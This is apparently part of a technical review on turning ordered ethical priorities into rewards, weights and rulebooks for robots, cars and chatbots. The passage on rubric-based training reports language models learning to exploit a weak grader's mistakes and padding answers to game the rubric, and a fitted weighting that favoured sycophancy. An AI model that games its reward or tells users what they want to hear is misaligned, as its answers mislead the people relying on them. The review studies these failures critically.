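Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues, in *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for guaranteeing alignment with multiple values*, extend the method to any number of ordered values. They treat the agent's task as one more value, called achievement, which the designer may not rank first. They prove that suitable weights exist for any order of priority in a finite environment. The proof merges the two lowest-ranked values into one reward with a suitable weight, then adds the next value, and so on. To find the weights, the algorithm again computes the convex hull, then solves a *linear program*, an optimisation problem with a linear objective and linear constraints. The program minimises the ethical policy's combined total while keeping it higher than that of every other policy on the hull.

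Their example is a car on a grid with pedestrians and bumpy patches, where safety comes first, then comfort, then achievement. Hitting a pedestrian subtracts 10 from the safety score, and driving over a bump subtracts 10 from the comfort score. The best policy reaches the destination without doing either, and scores 6 for achievement and 0 for both comfort and safety. A policy chosen only for achievement would score 10 for achievement, −20 for comfort and −7.5 for safety.

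The resulting weights are 1 for achievement, 0.75 for comfort and 0.55 for safety, so the value with the highest priority has the smallest weight. These weights meet the program's requirement of ranking one policy above the others in one environment. Since that policy has no violations, the weights only have to make violations lose more reward than they gain. But if the car had to choose between hitting a pedestrian and driving over a bump, it would hit the pedestrian, because that would lose 5.5 points and the bump would lose 7.5 (author's own arithmetic).

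These weights match the rule-based reasoner's choices but not its rankings. A designer who expects situations that the computation didn't include needs weights that meet the stricter condition for lexical priority. The smallest weights preserve more reward but don't protect against unforeseen dilemmas.

The method also slows down as the number of values grows. On artificial grid worlds with seven cells along each dimension and one dimension per value, it took about 6 seconds for four values, 49 seconds for five, 12 minutes for six and 4.8 hours for seven. Computing the hull took nearly all of the time. Changing the order of priority afterwards takes little computation, because the hull already contains a best policy for every order.

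### Rules about what has already happened

These theorems assume that the rewards capture the ethics, but the rewards depend only on the current state and action. Many rules, such as "do not wake the patient twice" or "enter only after asking", also depend on the past.

Suppose a care robot should remind a patient to take medicine. One reminder is better than none, but two are worse than none because they upset the patient. If the state doesn't record past reminders, each one earns the same reward r. This r must be positive for one reminder to score higher than none, but negative for two to score lower than none. Discounting changes the size of the total but not its sign, so no value of r gives the right ranking (author's own example).

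A limit on a total has the same problem. If a robot may sound its horn three times a day without ethical penalty, the reward for each of those three must be zero. The fourth then gets no penalty either, unless the state includes a count of that day's horn uses (author's own example). Capping a metric separately at each step doesn't help, because this rule limits the day's total.

The policy may also need a memory. Deschamps, Chaput and Matignon survey the relevant results in *Multi-objective reinforcement learning*. If the agent maximises a weighted sum, some optimal policy always takes the same action in the same state. If the score is non-linear, a policy that takes account of the past can do better than any policy with one fixed action per state.

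Their example is a delivery company that wants to maximise deliveries to whichever of its two large clients gets fewer. A policy that always picks the same client in the same state scores 0, but one that remembers past deliveries can alternate and give each client five out of ten. No weighted sum favours alternating. With equal weights, every split of ten deliveries has the same total, and with unequal weights, the total is highest when the client with the larger weight gets all ten (author's own arithmetic).

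The company could instead toss a coin each morning and serve only the winner that day. Each client would then average five deliveries a day, but one would get nothing on any given day. Deschamps and colleagues note that this is acceptable if the score applies to the long-run averages, but not if every day has to be fair. The designer faces the same choice when deciding whether to cap a metric before or after averaging it.

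The usual fix is to add the missing facts to the state. If the state records whether the robot has already given a reminder, the reward can be positive for the first reminder and strongly negative for any later one. Similarly, if the state records whether the robot has asked permission, the reward for entering a room can depend on that. Both rules are then about the current state, so ethical embedding applies again. However, each yes-or-no fact can double the number of states, so adding ten can multiply it by 1,024.

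### Filtering out forbidden policies

Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein, in *Ethically Compliant Sequential Decision Making*, keep ethics out of the reward. Their system looks for the policy that performs best at its task among those that meet a moral requirement. An ethical governor similarly vetoes bad actions, but it checks only the next action. Filtering whole policies can also keep the machine out of situations where every available action is bad.

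The authors define three requirements, loosely based on ethical theories:

- *Divine command theory*: the policy has no chance of entering a forbidden state.
- *Prima facie duties*: the expected total penalty for neglected duties stays within a tolerance.
- *Virtue ethics*: every action the policy takes appears in an example set by a moral exemplar.

They acknowledge that these are simplifications. These simplifications let each requirement become a linear constraint on how often the policy takes each action in each state, so a linear program can find the best permitted policy.

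Svegliato and colleagues call the loss in task performance the *price of morality*. In their simulations of a car driving through a city, forbidding the most hazardous speeds reduced the policy's value by 15% to 20% compared with the unrestricted policy. Under prima facie duties, raising the tolerance from 3 to 9 reduced the loss from 16–24% to 7–19%. The strictest version of virtue ethics, which kept the car off highways and away from crowded places, led to a loss of between 30% and 94%, depending on the journey.

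In the same study, seven planning and robotics experts tried to build a car that would never drive fast in heavy pedestrian traffic. It could drive fast in light traffic, or at normal speed in heavy traffic, at most once per journey on average. Each expert tried once by changing the reward and once by specifying duties and a tolerance. Specifying duties took 24 minutes on average, and every policy met the requirement and was the best possible at the task. Changing the reward took 45 minutes on average, and most of the policies either broke the requirement or were slower than they needed to be.

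Seven people are a small sample, and the task suited the authors' method because it stated the ethics as a limit. Maximizing a reward may not meet such a limit exactly. Suppose one policy averages 0.6 violations per journey and a faster one averages 1.4. The best policy within a limit of 1 may pick one of the two at random with equal probability. No reward makes this mixture better than both, because its expected total is always halfway between theirs (author's own example). The authors' simulated car acts at random on one road when following prima facie duties. Deschamps and colleagues warn that random policies can be ethically questionable where people need strong guarantees, as in medical treatment.

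A filter's main weakness is that it only separates permitted policies from forbidden ones. If every policy is forbidden, the program has no solution, and Svegliato and colleagues advise the developer to reconsider the model or the requirement. The 2019 robot's rules can still rank the options in such a case. They rank leaving the human 1.4 metres from danger above leaving the human 1.3 metres away, while a filter that requires 1.5 metres rejects both.

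### Optimising one criterion after another

The machine can avoid this dead end by doing as well as possible on the most important criterion, whatever level that turns out to be, before considering the next. Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, developed this idea for learning agents, building on a simpler algorithm from 1998. Their agent keeps a separate estimate, for each reward, of what each action will bring in the long run. In each state, it chooses as follows:

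1. It finds the best action for the top-priority reward and keeps every action within a small tolerance of it.
2. From these, it keeps the actions within the tolerance of the best on the next reward.
3. It continues down the list and picks at random from whatever is left.

During training, it sometimes tries a random action instead. The designer doesn't need weights or any advance knowledge of how much safety is achievable.

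Skalse and colleagues prove that this agent eventually learns a policy that follows the order of priority exactly. The theorem requires finitely many states and actions, bounded rewards, and an agent that keeps trying every action in every state. The tolerance must also be smaller than the smallest difference between any two actions' true values. The authors call this last condition "quite strong", because the designer generally can't know the limit beforehand. (Read literally, it also rules out exact ties, which would leave the lower rewards nothing to decide. Presumably it is meant to apply only to actions whose values differ.)

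Even if the tolerance is too large, the eventual loss in each of the two most important rewards is at most the tolerance divided by 1 − γ, where γ is the discount factor. A tolerance of 0.1 with γ = 0.99 allows a loss of up to 10 points (author's own arithmetic), so small concessions at each step can add up to a large loss.

The agent measures the tolerance from the best available action, which avoids the cycles that a margin between pairs of options produces. But the agent's choice can depend on which other options are available. With a tolerance of 1, an agent choosing among (2, 0), (1, 10) and (0, 20) discards (0, 20) and picks (1, 10). Without (2, 0), it keeps both remaining options and picks (0, 20) (author's own example). No fixed score for each option reproduces both choices.

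The guarantee covers only the agent's final policy. The agent has to try every action in every state, including the harmful ones, and Skalse and colleagues do not claim that it is safe while learning. A designer would presumably have to train it in simulation.

### Rulebooks and weights that shrink

In automated driving, a planner has to pick an acceleration and a degree of steering from continuous ranges many times a second, so it can't list every possible policy. Some researchers specify what the car should do in a *rulebook*, a finite set of rules with an order of priority. Each rule gives a possible decision a number for how badly the decision violates it, with 0 meaning no violation. In the version that Penlington and colleagues use, the order is complete, and the rules can cover anything from collisions to local driving customs.

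The usual way to follow a rulebook, called the *preemptive* approach, is to minimise violations of the top rule, then of the next rule without making the top one worse, and so on. Because the search for each rule doesn't account for the rules below it, it may end on a solution that looks acceptable at that level but leaves no good options for the lower rules.

Lexicographic Descent instead uses the weighted sum with shrinking lower weights mentioned earlier, so it considers all the rules from the start. The weights depend on a number k that grows during the search, and the ratio of each rule's weight to the weight of the rule above must approach zero as k grows. Penlington and colleagues prove that if the rulebook ranks one option above another, the better option has the lower sum once k is large enough. This holds because, when both sums are divided by the weight of the highest-priority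 rule on which the options differ, the difference on that rule stays the same while the contribution of the lower rules shrinks towards zero.

No single value of k works for every pair of options on a continuous scale, for the same reason that no fixed weights do. If the higher rule has weight 1 and the lower rule has weight 1/k, a violation of d on the higher rule outweighs a violation of 1 on the lower rule only if k is greater than 1/d. So k must exceed 100 if d is 0.01, and 10,000 if d is 0.0001 (author's own arithmetic).

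If the rules are smooth, the set of possible decisions is convex, and each round of the search makes enough progress, the search is guaranteed to approach points where no small change would reduce violations of the top rule. Such a point may still be far from the best solution. The preemptive approach has the same guarantee.

The speed at which the lower weights shrink strongly affects how often the search finds the best solution. In a two-rule test problem, 10,000 searches started from random points. When the lower weight shrank exponentially, 2.5% of the searches reached the best solution. When it shrank roughly in proportion to 1/k, 73.5% did, and with a still slower schedule, all of them did. If the weight shrinks too fast, the lower rule loses its influence before it can steer the search out of a bad region.

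The authors then compared Lexicographic Descent with the preemptive approach in simulated driving, using recorded traffic. The five rules, in order of priority, covered collisions, staying on the correct carriageway, the speed limit, arriving on time and keeping in lane. The two methods tied in 117 of 150 ordinary scenarios, and Lexicographic Descent had lower average violations on every rule. The preemptive approach did badly in just a few cases, including two in which the car left the road and stopped.

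The harder test had 15 variants of a scene in which another vehicle cuts in front of the car and joins a traffic jam. The car can satisfy the top three rules by waiting behind the jam or by changing lane, and the rulebook prefers changing lane because arriving on time ranks above keeping in lane. Lexicographic Descent changed lane in 14 variants and had the better result under the rulebook in 13. The preemptive approach waited in all 15. The average violations nevertheless look quite different:

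| Rule, in order of priority | Lexicographic Descent | Preemptive approach |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid collisions | 0.0038 | 0.000056 |
| Correct carriageway | 0.051 | 0 |
| Speed limit | 0.00035 | 0 |
| Arrive on time | 0.26 | 1.2 |
| Keep in lane | 0.25 | 0.026 |

Lexicographic Descent did worse on average on each of the three most important rules. In one variant, the other vehicle pushed the car onto the shoulder, and in another the car briefly broke the speed limit. Applying the rulebook to the averages would therefore favor the preemptive approach, even though Lexicographic Descent had more wins. For a safety-critical machine, the averages seem at least as important as the number of wins, because a few serious failures can matter more than many small improvements.

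The settings in this test were also far from the limit the theorem describes. The planner stopped after 480 steps, when each rule had only about 2.2 times the weight of the rule below it (author's own arithmetic). With weights this similar, a larger improvement on a lower rule can easily outweigh a small violation of a higher one.

### Guarantees, costs and failures

| Method | Guarantee | Main cost | Typical failure |
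|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical embedding | Every optimal policy follows the priorities in a finite, known environment | Computing the hull, which takes hours with seven values | The weights give wrong answers after the environment changes |
| Filtering policies | The chosen policy meets the requirement, if the model is accurate | Solving one constrained optimisation problem | Nothing passes the filter |
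| Optimising criteria in turn | The agent eventually learns the policy that the priorities favour, in a finite environment | Separate estimates for each reward and a long period of trial and error | Harm during training, or a tolerance that is too large |
| Lexicographic Descent | The search approaches a point where small changes no longer improve the top rule | A gradient-based search for every decision, with a carefully chosen schedule | The search stops early and trades away a higher rule |

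Of these methods, only ethical embedding produces a fixed reward that a designer can give to any standard learning algorithm. If the designer can also change the algorithm, filtering suits absolute prohibitions, and optimising the criteria in turn is better when the machine may have to choose between bad options.

### A benchmark for ordered norms

*MoralityGym* (Rosen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) is a shared benchmark for learning agents that must follow norms in order of priority. It contains 98 small grid environments modelled on the trolley problem, in which the agent can move, pull levers and push people, animals or robots. The agent earns 100 points for reaching its goal, and loses 1 point per step and 100 if it is harmed. A separate *morality metric* measures how well its policy follows the norms, so an agent can complete its task and still get a low moral score.

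The morality metric is itself a weighted sum. Each norm gets a mark from 0 to 1, and the designer chooses the smallest difference in marks that should count, such as 0.01. The weights are large enough that a difference of that size on one norm outweighs all lower-ranked norms combined, as lexical priority requires. With two norms, the weights are 200 and 1. A third norm at the top would need a weight of 20,200 (author's own arithmetic).

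In one environment, a trolley is about to kill five people. The agent can do nothing, throw a switch so that the trolley kills three other people, or push one bystander onto the track, which kills the bystander and saves the five. The two norms are to avoid harming anyone by pushing them and to minimise deaths. The metric gives the following scores, depending on which norm comes first (author's own arithmetic):

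| Action | Avoid personal harm first | Minimise deaths first |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.995 | 0.005 |
| Throw the switch | 0.997 | 0.403 |
| Push the bystander | 0.004 | 0.796 |

Rosen and colleagues tested standard methods for safe reinforcement learning and report important limitations in tasks of this kind. These methods typically maximise reward while keeping each cost below a fixed limit. That may be part of the problem, because separate limits don't determine which norm the agent should break when it can't satisfy them all.

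When avoiding personal harm comes first, throwing the switch scores only 0.002 more than doing nothing, although it saves two lives. An agent that throws the switch in 99 episodes and pushes the bystander in one would score 0.987, which is lower than an agent that always lets the five people die (author's own arithmetic). The benchmark runs 100 episodes by default to estimate each score, so a single push can decide which of the two agents ranks higher.

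## Estimating weights from the reasoner's choices

A designer who knows that the reasoner follows strict priority can calculate large enough weights from the steps and ranges of the metrics. Many rules don't have such a simple structure. For these, the designer can run the reasoner on a sample of situations, record its choices, and look for weights that lead to the same ones. Because the reasoner is a program, the designer can run it on as many situations as the search requires.

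### From choices to inequalities

Suppose the reasoner chooses option x over option y. A weighted sum agrees if it gives x the higher score, which means that

w₁(m₁(x) − m₁(y)) + … + wₙ(mₙ(x) − mₙ(y)) > 0

The designer knows how the options differ on each metric, so each choice gives an inequality in which only the weights are unknown. A choice of one option out of five gives four inequalities, because the chosen option has to score higher than each of the others.

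For example, a care robot decides how closely to watch a patient at night. It gives each plan two scores from 0 to 10, one for the patient's safety and one for the patient's privacy. The designer sets the weight on privacy to 1 and runs the reasoner on four pairs of plans, with each plan written as (safety, privacy). The care robot example and its arithmetic, here and below, are the author's own.

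| Choice | Chosen plan | Rejected plan | Difference | Weight on safety must be |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (6, 2) | (4, 5) | (+2, −3) | above 1.5 |
| 2 | (3, 9) | (5, 2) | (−2, +7) | below 3.5 |
| 3 | (7, 1) | (6, 2) | (+1, −1) | above 1 |
| 4 | (7, 6) | (9, 1) | (−2, +5) | below 2.5 |

If the weight on privacy is set to 1, any weight on safety between 1.5 and 2.5 reproduces all four choices. Privacy's weight can be set to 1 without loss of generality because only the ratio of the weights affects the ranking, and adding the inequalities for choices 1 and 4 shows that privacy's weight must be positive.

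A linear program can find the weights when there are too many metrics, such as twenty, to work them out from a table by eye. Linear programs can't require a value to be "more than 0", so the designer requires each weighted difference to be at least 1. This doesn't rule out any ranking, because multiplying all the weights by a large enough number raises every positive difference to at least 1.

The program can also prove that no weights exist. A theorem that Paul Gordan proved in 1873 implies that no weights exist only if some of the differences, each multiplied by a positive number, add up to zero on every metric. Adding the matching inequalities, multiplied by the same numbers, gives 0 > 0. The two verdicts that ruled out a weighted sum of uncapped metrics earlier are an example, since their differences, (1, −5) and (−1, 5), add up to zero. The designer can see from such a sum which choices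 conflict.

### Many weights fit the same choices

Weights of 1.6 and 2.4 on safety both reproduce the robot's four choices, but they rank some other plans differently. The plan (4, 5) beats (5, 3) by 11.4 to 11 with a weight of 1.6, but loses by 14.6 to 15 with a weight of 2.4. The designer can find out whether the weight is above or below 2 by asking the reasoner to choose between these two plans.

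A choice between (5, 2) and (4, 5) would not narrow the range, because (5, 2) wins only if safety's weight is above 3, which is outside the range. The choice is still useful as a check, because if the reasoner picked (5, 2), no weighted sum of these two metrics would fit its choices.

Ten questions that each halve the range of possible weights would narrow it to about a thousandth of its original size, if the designer could construct plans with fine enough marks. If marks must be whole numbers, the designer runs out of useful questions sooner, and the remaining weights all rank every pair of plans the same way. They can still rank gambles differently, because a gamble's average marks can fall between whole numbers.

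The choice of questions matters even more when the reasoner follows strict priority. With three metrics scored in whole numbers from 0 to 10, only pairs like (5, 0, 0) against (4, 10, 10) force the top weight up to its full size, and these make up just 10 of the 885,115 possible pairs (author's own arithmetic). A random sample of a few thousand pairs would probably miss all 10, and the fitted top weight could be too small. A designer who suspects strict priority can reduce this risk by asking about those pairs directly.

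### When no weights fit

Suppose the reasoner also chooses (4, 1) over (2, 6), a difference of (+2, −5). This is the opposite of the difference in choice 4, where the reasoner gave up 2 points of safety for 5 of privacy. It now refuses the same exchange, so no weights fit both choices.

One repair is to transform a metric. The reasoner accepted the exchange when the patient was very safe and refused it when the patient was in more danger, so perhaps safety counts for more at the low end. The designer can add a third metric, equal to safety capped at 5, and use the score

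2 × safety + capped safety + privacy

This makes each point of safety worth 3 up to a mark of 5 and 2 beyond it, and it reproduces all five choices.

The conflict might instead come from an interaction that the two metrics leave out. Perhaps the patient in choice 4 had asked to be left alone. The score also reproduces all five choices if safety has a weight of 3 and privacy has a weight of 2 after such a request and 1 otherwise. To tell which repair is right, the designer can put choice 4 to the reasoner again without the request. The score with capped safety still ranks (7, 6) higher, while the score with the interaction ranks (9, 1) higher. Adding metrics can also lead to overfitting, since a separate metric for every choice could fit any choices at all. This is one reason to test the score on new cases.

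The remaining option is to keep the simple score and accept some errors. The designer lets each weighted difference fall short of 1, multiplies each shortfall by a penalty, and has the linear program minimise the total. Setting the penalties is an ethical judgement, even if they are all equal. If the designer sets a higher penalty for leaving a patient in danger than for intruding on a safe one, the program can return weights of 3 for safety and 1 for privacy. The robot then gets only choice 4 wrong, where it watches a safe patient too closely. If the penalties are reversed, the program can return weights of 2 and 1, and the robot leaves a patient at a safety mark of 2 when 4 was possible.

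Minimising the number of wrong choices is in general a much harder problem than minimising the total shortfall, so designers usually settle for minimising the shortfall.

### Estimating the weights of reasons

A linear program no longer works if one consideration can change the weight of another and the designer doesn't know by how much. *Estimating Weights of Reasons Using Metaheuristics* (Alcaraz, Knoks and Streit, 2024) deals with this case. In its model, each option has reasons for and against it, and each reason has a weight. Other facts can strengthen a reason, weaken it or cancel it. An option's score is the total weight of the reasons for it minus the total weight of the reasons against it. The options with the highest score are permissible.

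In their example, you have promised your mother to eat a piece of cake, and your hungry niece is sitting next to you. The promise has a weight of 2, and so does the pleasure that either of you would take in the cake. Your niece's hunger has a weight of 3. She stole a toy earlier, which is a reason of weight 3 against rewarding her, but her regret reduces that weight by 2. Your mother then releases you from the promise, so it no longer counts. In the simplest version of the model, giving your niece the cake scores 3 + 2 − 1 = 4 and eating it yourself scores 2 (author's own arithmetic), so you should give it to her.

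Alcaraz and colleagues estimate such weights from known verdicts using a *genetic algorithm*, a search method loosely based on natural selection. The algorithm keeps ten candidate lists of weights and rates each by how many training cases it gets right. It then combines parts of different lists, favouring the better ones, and changes some weights at random. It repeats this process for up to 100 rounds.

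The researchers tested the method on artificial cases. They generated a random network of considerations with known weights, drew 500 cases from it with five options each, and hid the weights from the algorithm. The algorithm learned from 200 cases and was tested on the other 300. It got about 90% of the new cases right with 50 considerations and more than 80% with 100. Replacing about 40% of the training verdicts with random ones made little difference.

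A baseline that gave every consideration the same weight already got 62% to 73% right, depending on how the model combined the considerations. By this report's calculation from the study's figures, estimating the weights added 22 to 28 percentage points. The authors put the gain at 30 to 40 points, which is closer to the gap between the baseline and a perfect score.

The artificial verdicts also came from models of the same family as the one being fitted, so close-fitting weights were nearly certain to exist. A designer with a real reasoner doesn't know whether such weights exist. Random errors are also fairly harmless because they don't favour any consideration, whereas an expert who always undervalued privacy would shift the estimated weight on privacy. Alcaraz and colleagues say the method is not ready for real use. It also needs somebody to supply the network of considerations.

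### Learning minimum differences instead of weights

The computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson built GenEth, a program that learns from ethicists' choices without using weights. *Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent* (Liao, Anderson and Anderson, 2018) describes how it works. The ethicists supply pairs of actions where they agree which action is better. Each action has a whole number for every duty, positive if the action satisfies the duty and negative if it violates it.

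GenEth learns a *principle* from these pairs, which consists of one or more lists of minimum differences. One action is preferable to another if the differences between them meet every minimum on at least one list. GenEth starts with the lowest possible minimums and raises them until the principle rejects every wrong verdict in the training cases and accepts every right one. Liao and colleagues use such a principle in a robot that looks after an elderly person. The robot has seven duties, such as minimising harm and respecting autonomy, and six actions, such as giving a medication reminder or notifying an overseer. It ranks the actions using the principle and carries out the top one.

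A list of minimums is easier to read than a set of weights, and it can express a limit, such as never accepting more than a certain loss of autonomy. However, the principle only has to be right about the training cases. On other pairs it may go round in a circle. The care robot's first four choices, for example, fit a principle with these two lists:

- at least 1 point more safety, and at most 3 points less privacy
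- at most 2 points less safety, and at least 5 points more privacy

By the first list, (5, 0) beats (4, 3) and (4, 3) beats (3, 6), but by the second, (3, 6) beats (5, 0). These preferences form a cycle, so no score can match the principle, including one whose weights are fitted to the same four choices.

This principle also depends only on differences, so the care robot's fifth choice again contradicts choice 4. GenEth resolves such contradictions in a dialogue with the ethicists, which can lead to new duties or finer degrees. Alcaraz and colleagues point out that GenEth cannot use inconsistent cases until somebody removes the inconsistencies, while their own method can use them as they are.

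### Rewards fitted to a ranking set by rules

Chatbot developers have met the same problem on a much larger scale. They need a reward to train language models by reinforcement learning, but they often have written rules for how the chatbot should respond instead. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI fitted a weighted sum to such rules.

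If a user asks for something the chatbot should refuse, the rules rank a short, polite refusal above a judgemental one, and both above an answer with forbidden content. A second language model estimates the probability that simple statements about each answer are true, such as that it contains an apology. The metrics are these probabilities and estimates of how well the answer fits each rank. There are 18 to 23 metrics, depending on the kind of request. The total reward is a weighted sum of these metrics plus an existing reward for helpfulness.

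For every pair of answers that the rules rank, the better one should score at least 1 point more, and the fitting procedure minimises the average shortfall from that margin. Statisticians call this shortfall the *hinge loss*. The calculation is the same as for the care robot, with all errors counted equally. Here, though, the helpfulness reward stays fixed, so the size of the weights matters as well as their ratios. They have to be large enough to outweigh the helpfulness reward when it favours a harmful answer.

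Mu and colleagues fitted the weights to about 6,700 prompts with four artificial answers each, although about 300 prompts per kind of request were enough. Fitting took a couple of minutes on a laptop. They then counted how often a worse answer scored above the ideal one in pairs held back from the fitting. If this happens too often, they suggest adding metrics or using a non-linear score, as with the care robot.

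The researchers then rated answers from three trained models without knowing which model had written which.

| Training | Safe answers | Answers without a needless refusal | Combined (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Human safety ratings | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Fitted rule-based reward | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

The rule-based reward had the best balance, though the model trained on human ratings was safer. The method depends heavily on how accurately the second language model grades the statements. The largest one graded 94% of them correctly and the smallest only 44%, and good weights cannot make up for metrics that are wrong more than half the time.

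### What later work on rubrics found

Since then, many researchers have trained models on *rubrics*, which are checklists of criteria for a good answer, often written separately for each question. These researchers mostly set the weights in advance instead of fitting them to a ranking. *AutoRule* (2025) gives all its rules equal weight and adds the fraction that an answer satisfies to the usual learned reward.

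Training against a rubric can make answers worse. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models on medical and scientific questions, with another model checking whether the answers met the criteria. When the checker was weak, the trained model learned to exploit its mistakes. Three stronger models unanimously rejected a growing share of the medical criteria for which the trained model newly got credit, rising from 39% to 65% during training. With a strong checker, the share stayed between 15% and 21%.

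Even then, the rubric favored longer answers that were more complete but less accurate. According to *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026), judges who used the rubric preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts, while judges without it preferred the original model's on 78.4%. About 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded answers for including certain content, which helped longer answers.

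*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports tests of a small model on medical questions. Training raised the model's score on the kind of rubric used in training from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate criteria written by doctors, such as whether the answer clearly states an urgent referral, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The paper attributes much of this decline to the weighted sum, which let the model make up for missing a critical decision by adding easy advice. Even before training, mentioning a relevant item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9.

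The researchers then grouped the criteria without rewording them, and gave credit for a group only if the answer met every criterion in it. This recovered about a third of the loss. Their full method, which also cancels a group's credit if the answer has a fault such as delaying urgent care, reached 36.8, still well below the untrained model. Addition therefore seems to explain only part of the damage. Giving the critical criterion more weight than all the others together would also have made the exchange lower the score, provided the designer knew which criterion was critical.

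In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) turned the constitution that Anthropic wrote for its Claude models into 329 criteria and used the 89 most relevant to their tests. Three smaller language models each graded a set of answers on these criteria, then ranked the answers by how well they followed the constitution. The researchers fitted weights to each model's rankings.

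Their method allows for inconsistent rankings. It assumes that the chance of an answer coming first is proportional to the exponential of its score, and finds the weights that make the observed rankings most probable. This suits a language model, but it fails for a perfectly consistent reasoner whose rankings a weighted sum can reproduce. Doubling all the weights would then always make the observed choices more probable, so no finite weights would be best (author's own reasoning).

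When the researchers fitted weights to rankings by Gemma, Google's open model, *sycophancy* (telling users what they want to hear) got a positive weight, although the constitution discourages it. The fit had reproduced Gemma's choices rather than the rules Gemma was supposed to apply. A positive weight might also appear if sycophantic answers had some other merit that no criterion measured. Because sycophancy had its own weight, the researchers could see the problem and add a penalty, and the models they then trained were less influenced by users' opinions. They also tried a fit that required weights of zero or more for good traits and zero or less for bad ones. To give one criterion absolute priority, they first picked the answers that scored best on it, then used the weighted sum to choose among those.

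The choice of metrics can also limit which errors a fitted score copies. Gaebler and colleagues altered some of the rankings to favour job recommendations that fit gender stereotypes. Ordinary reward models learned the bias and passed it on to the models they trained, but the rubric-based score mostly did not. Its criterion for discrimination measures whether an answer treats men and women differently, not which of them benefits.

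### Weights that never consult a reasoner

Some designers choose weights without using ethical verdicts. Rigley, Chapman and colleagues (2025), in *ME*, note that programmers usually set rewards by trial and error, and propose using models that experts in the field already trust. For a drone that delivers emergency aid, they multiply predictions of the deaths, the people affected and the economic damage in each place. They report that this did better than rewards they had tuned by hand. However, doubling the economic damage raises the product as much as doubling the deaths, which would conflict with many ethical rules.

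Akay and colleagues, who derive their weights from simulations, measure the variance of a metric for each option over many simulated situations. They divide this by the total for all options to get the option's share p, and calculate the metric's *entropy*, a measure of how evenly the shares are spread:

E = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …)

The metric's weight is its entropy divided by the sum of the entropies of all the metrics.

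In the example, an autonomous weapon might operate in either of two scenarios. One metric, force protection, represents the military advantage of attacking. The other, proportionality, represents how ethically acceptable the attack is.

| Metric | Variances | Shares | Entropy | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Force protection | 7.0 and 2.5 | 0.74 and 0.26 | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| Proportionality | 1.0 and 4.0 | 0.20 and 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.46 |

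The average marks are 15 for force protection and 4 for proportionality in the first scenario, and 8 and 10 in the second. With these weights, the first scenario, which has more military advantage, scores higher, at 9.94 to 8.92. Another of their formulas gives a metric more weight the further its shares are from what an expert expected. It gives proportionality a weight of 0.93, and the second scenario then scores higher, at 9.86 to 4.77. The ranking therefore depends on which formula the designer picks, and a metric's shares can differ from what an expert expected without the metric being morally important.

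The entropy formula also conflicts with the authors' reasoning. They say that a metric should get a low weight if its variance is similar for every option, but the formula gives such a metric the most weight because entropy is highest when the shares are equal. If the variances for proportionality were 4 and 4, its weight would rise from 0.46 to 0.55. The overall size of the variances doesn't affect the weight, because variances of 0.001 and 0.001 give the same shares as 4 and 4 (author's own arithmetic).

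Even a formula that did what the authors intended would not measure moral importance. They write that if casualties are high in every scenario and hardly vary, casualties should get less weight. But a metric that is the same for every option cannot affect the choice between them, whatever its weight, so there is no need to lower the weight. The lower weight does harm when somebody later finds a plan that would halve the casualties, because the score then undervalues the lives it would save. The weights also depend on which situations the simulation includes, so adding more of one kind can change them even if what matters ethically stays the same.

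Weighting by variation makes more sense as a way to speed up learning. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) mentions a training method called POW3R, which gives more weight to criteria on which a group of answers differ. A criterion that every answer in the group meets, or that every answer fails, gives the learner no reason to prefer one answer to another.

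## Testing a score against the reasoner

Weights that reproduce a few hundred of the reasoner's choices can still get the next one wrong, and so can a score written by hand to follow a set of rules. The robot that came before the 2019 one used such a score, and its designers published the full formula, so anyone can check it against the rules. Vanderelst and Winfield (2017), in *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition*, tested it on Asimov's laws in four experiments, and the robot acted correctly in all of them. In some cases they didn't test, however, the score would lead the robot to break the First Law.

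### The 2017 robot's formula

The ethical robot works much like its successor, and a second robot again plays the human. Its options are two tables, A and B, and up to three interception points, leaving out any that it can't reach before the human does. The ethical robot predicts from the human's gaze which table the human is heading for, then simulates each option. The simulation assumes that both robots stop if they come within half a metre of each other.

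One of the tables is dangerous. For each option, the robot takes the human's final distance from it and converts that distance, d metres, into a safety value:

safety value = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(d − 0.25)))

The curve gives about 0.08 at the dangerous table, 0.5 at 25 centimetres, 0.92 at 50 centimetres and almost 1 at a metre. The same curve converts the robot's own distance from danger into a score. A third number, the order value, is 1 if the option carries out the human's order, −1 if it disregards the order and 0 if there is no order.

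The formula then has two branches:

- If the human's safety value is above 0.75, the score is the robot's safety value + the order value [?] 0.75.
- Otherwise, the score is the human's safety value.

A safety value of 0.75 corresponds to 36 centimetres (author's own arithmetic). Below that distance, only the human's safety is supposed to count. Beyond it, the human is safe enough for the robot to consider its orders and its own safety.

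The question mark stands for a symbol that is garbled in the paper's electronic text. The same placeholder replaces minus signs elsewhere in the paper, so the formula seems to subtract 0.75, but the symbol could also be a multiplication sign. *An architecture for ethical robots* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2016) gives an earlier formula, but it lacks this term and so doesn't show which sign is correct. The calculations below therefore cover subtraction, multiplication and addition.

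The robot switches to the option with the highest score only if that score beats the next best by at least 0.2. This margin stops noise in the measurements from making it switch back and forth constantly.

### Four successful experiments

Vanderelst and Winfield used the same code in every experiment and changed only the robots' goals, the orders and which table was dangerous. They show the robots' paths in five trials of each experiment.

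| Experiment | The human | The order | What the robot did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stands still | None | Gave up its own goal, the dangerous table, and went to the safe one |
| 2 | Stands still | Go to the dangerous table | Obeyed |
| 3 | Walks towards danger | None | Stopped the human, although this took it closer to danger than the human was |
| 4 | Walks towards danger | Go to the safe table | Stopped the human first, then obeyed |

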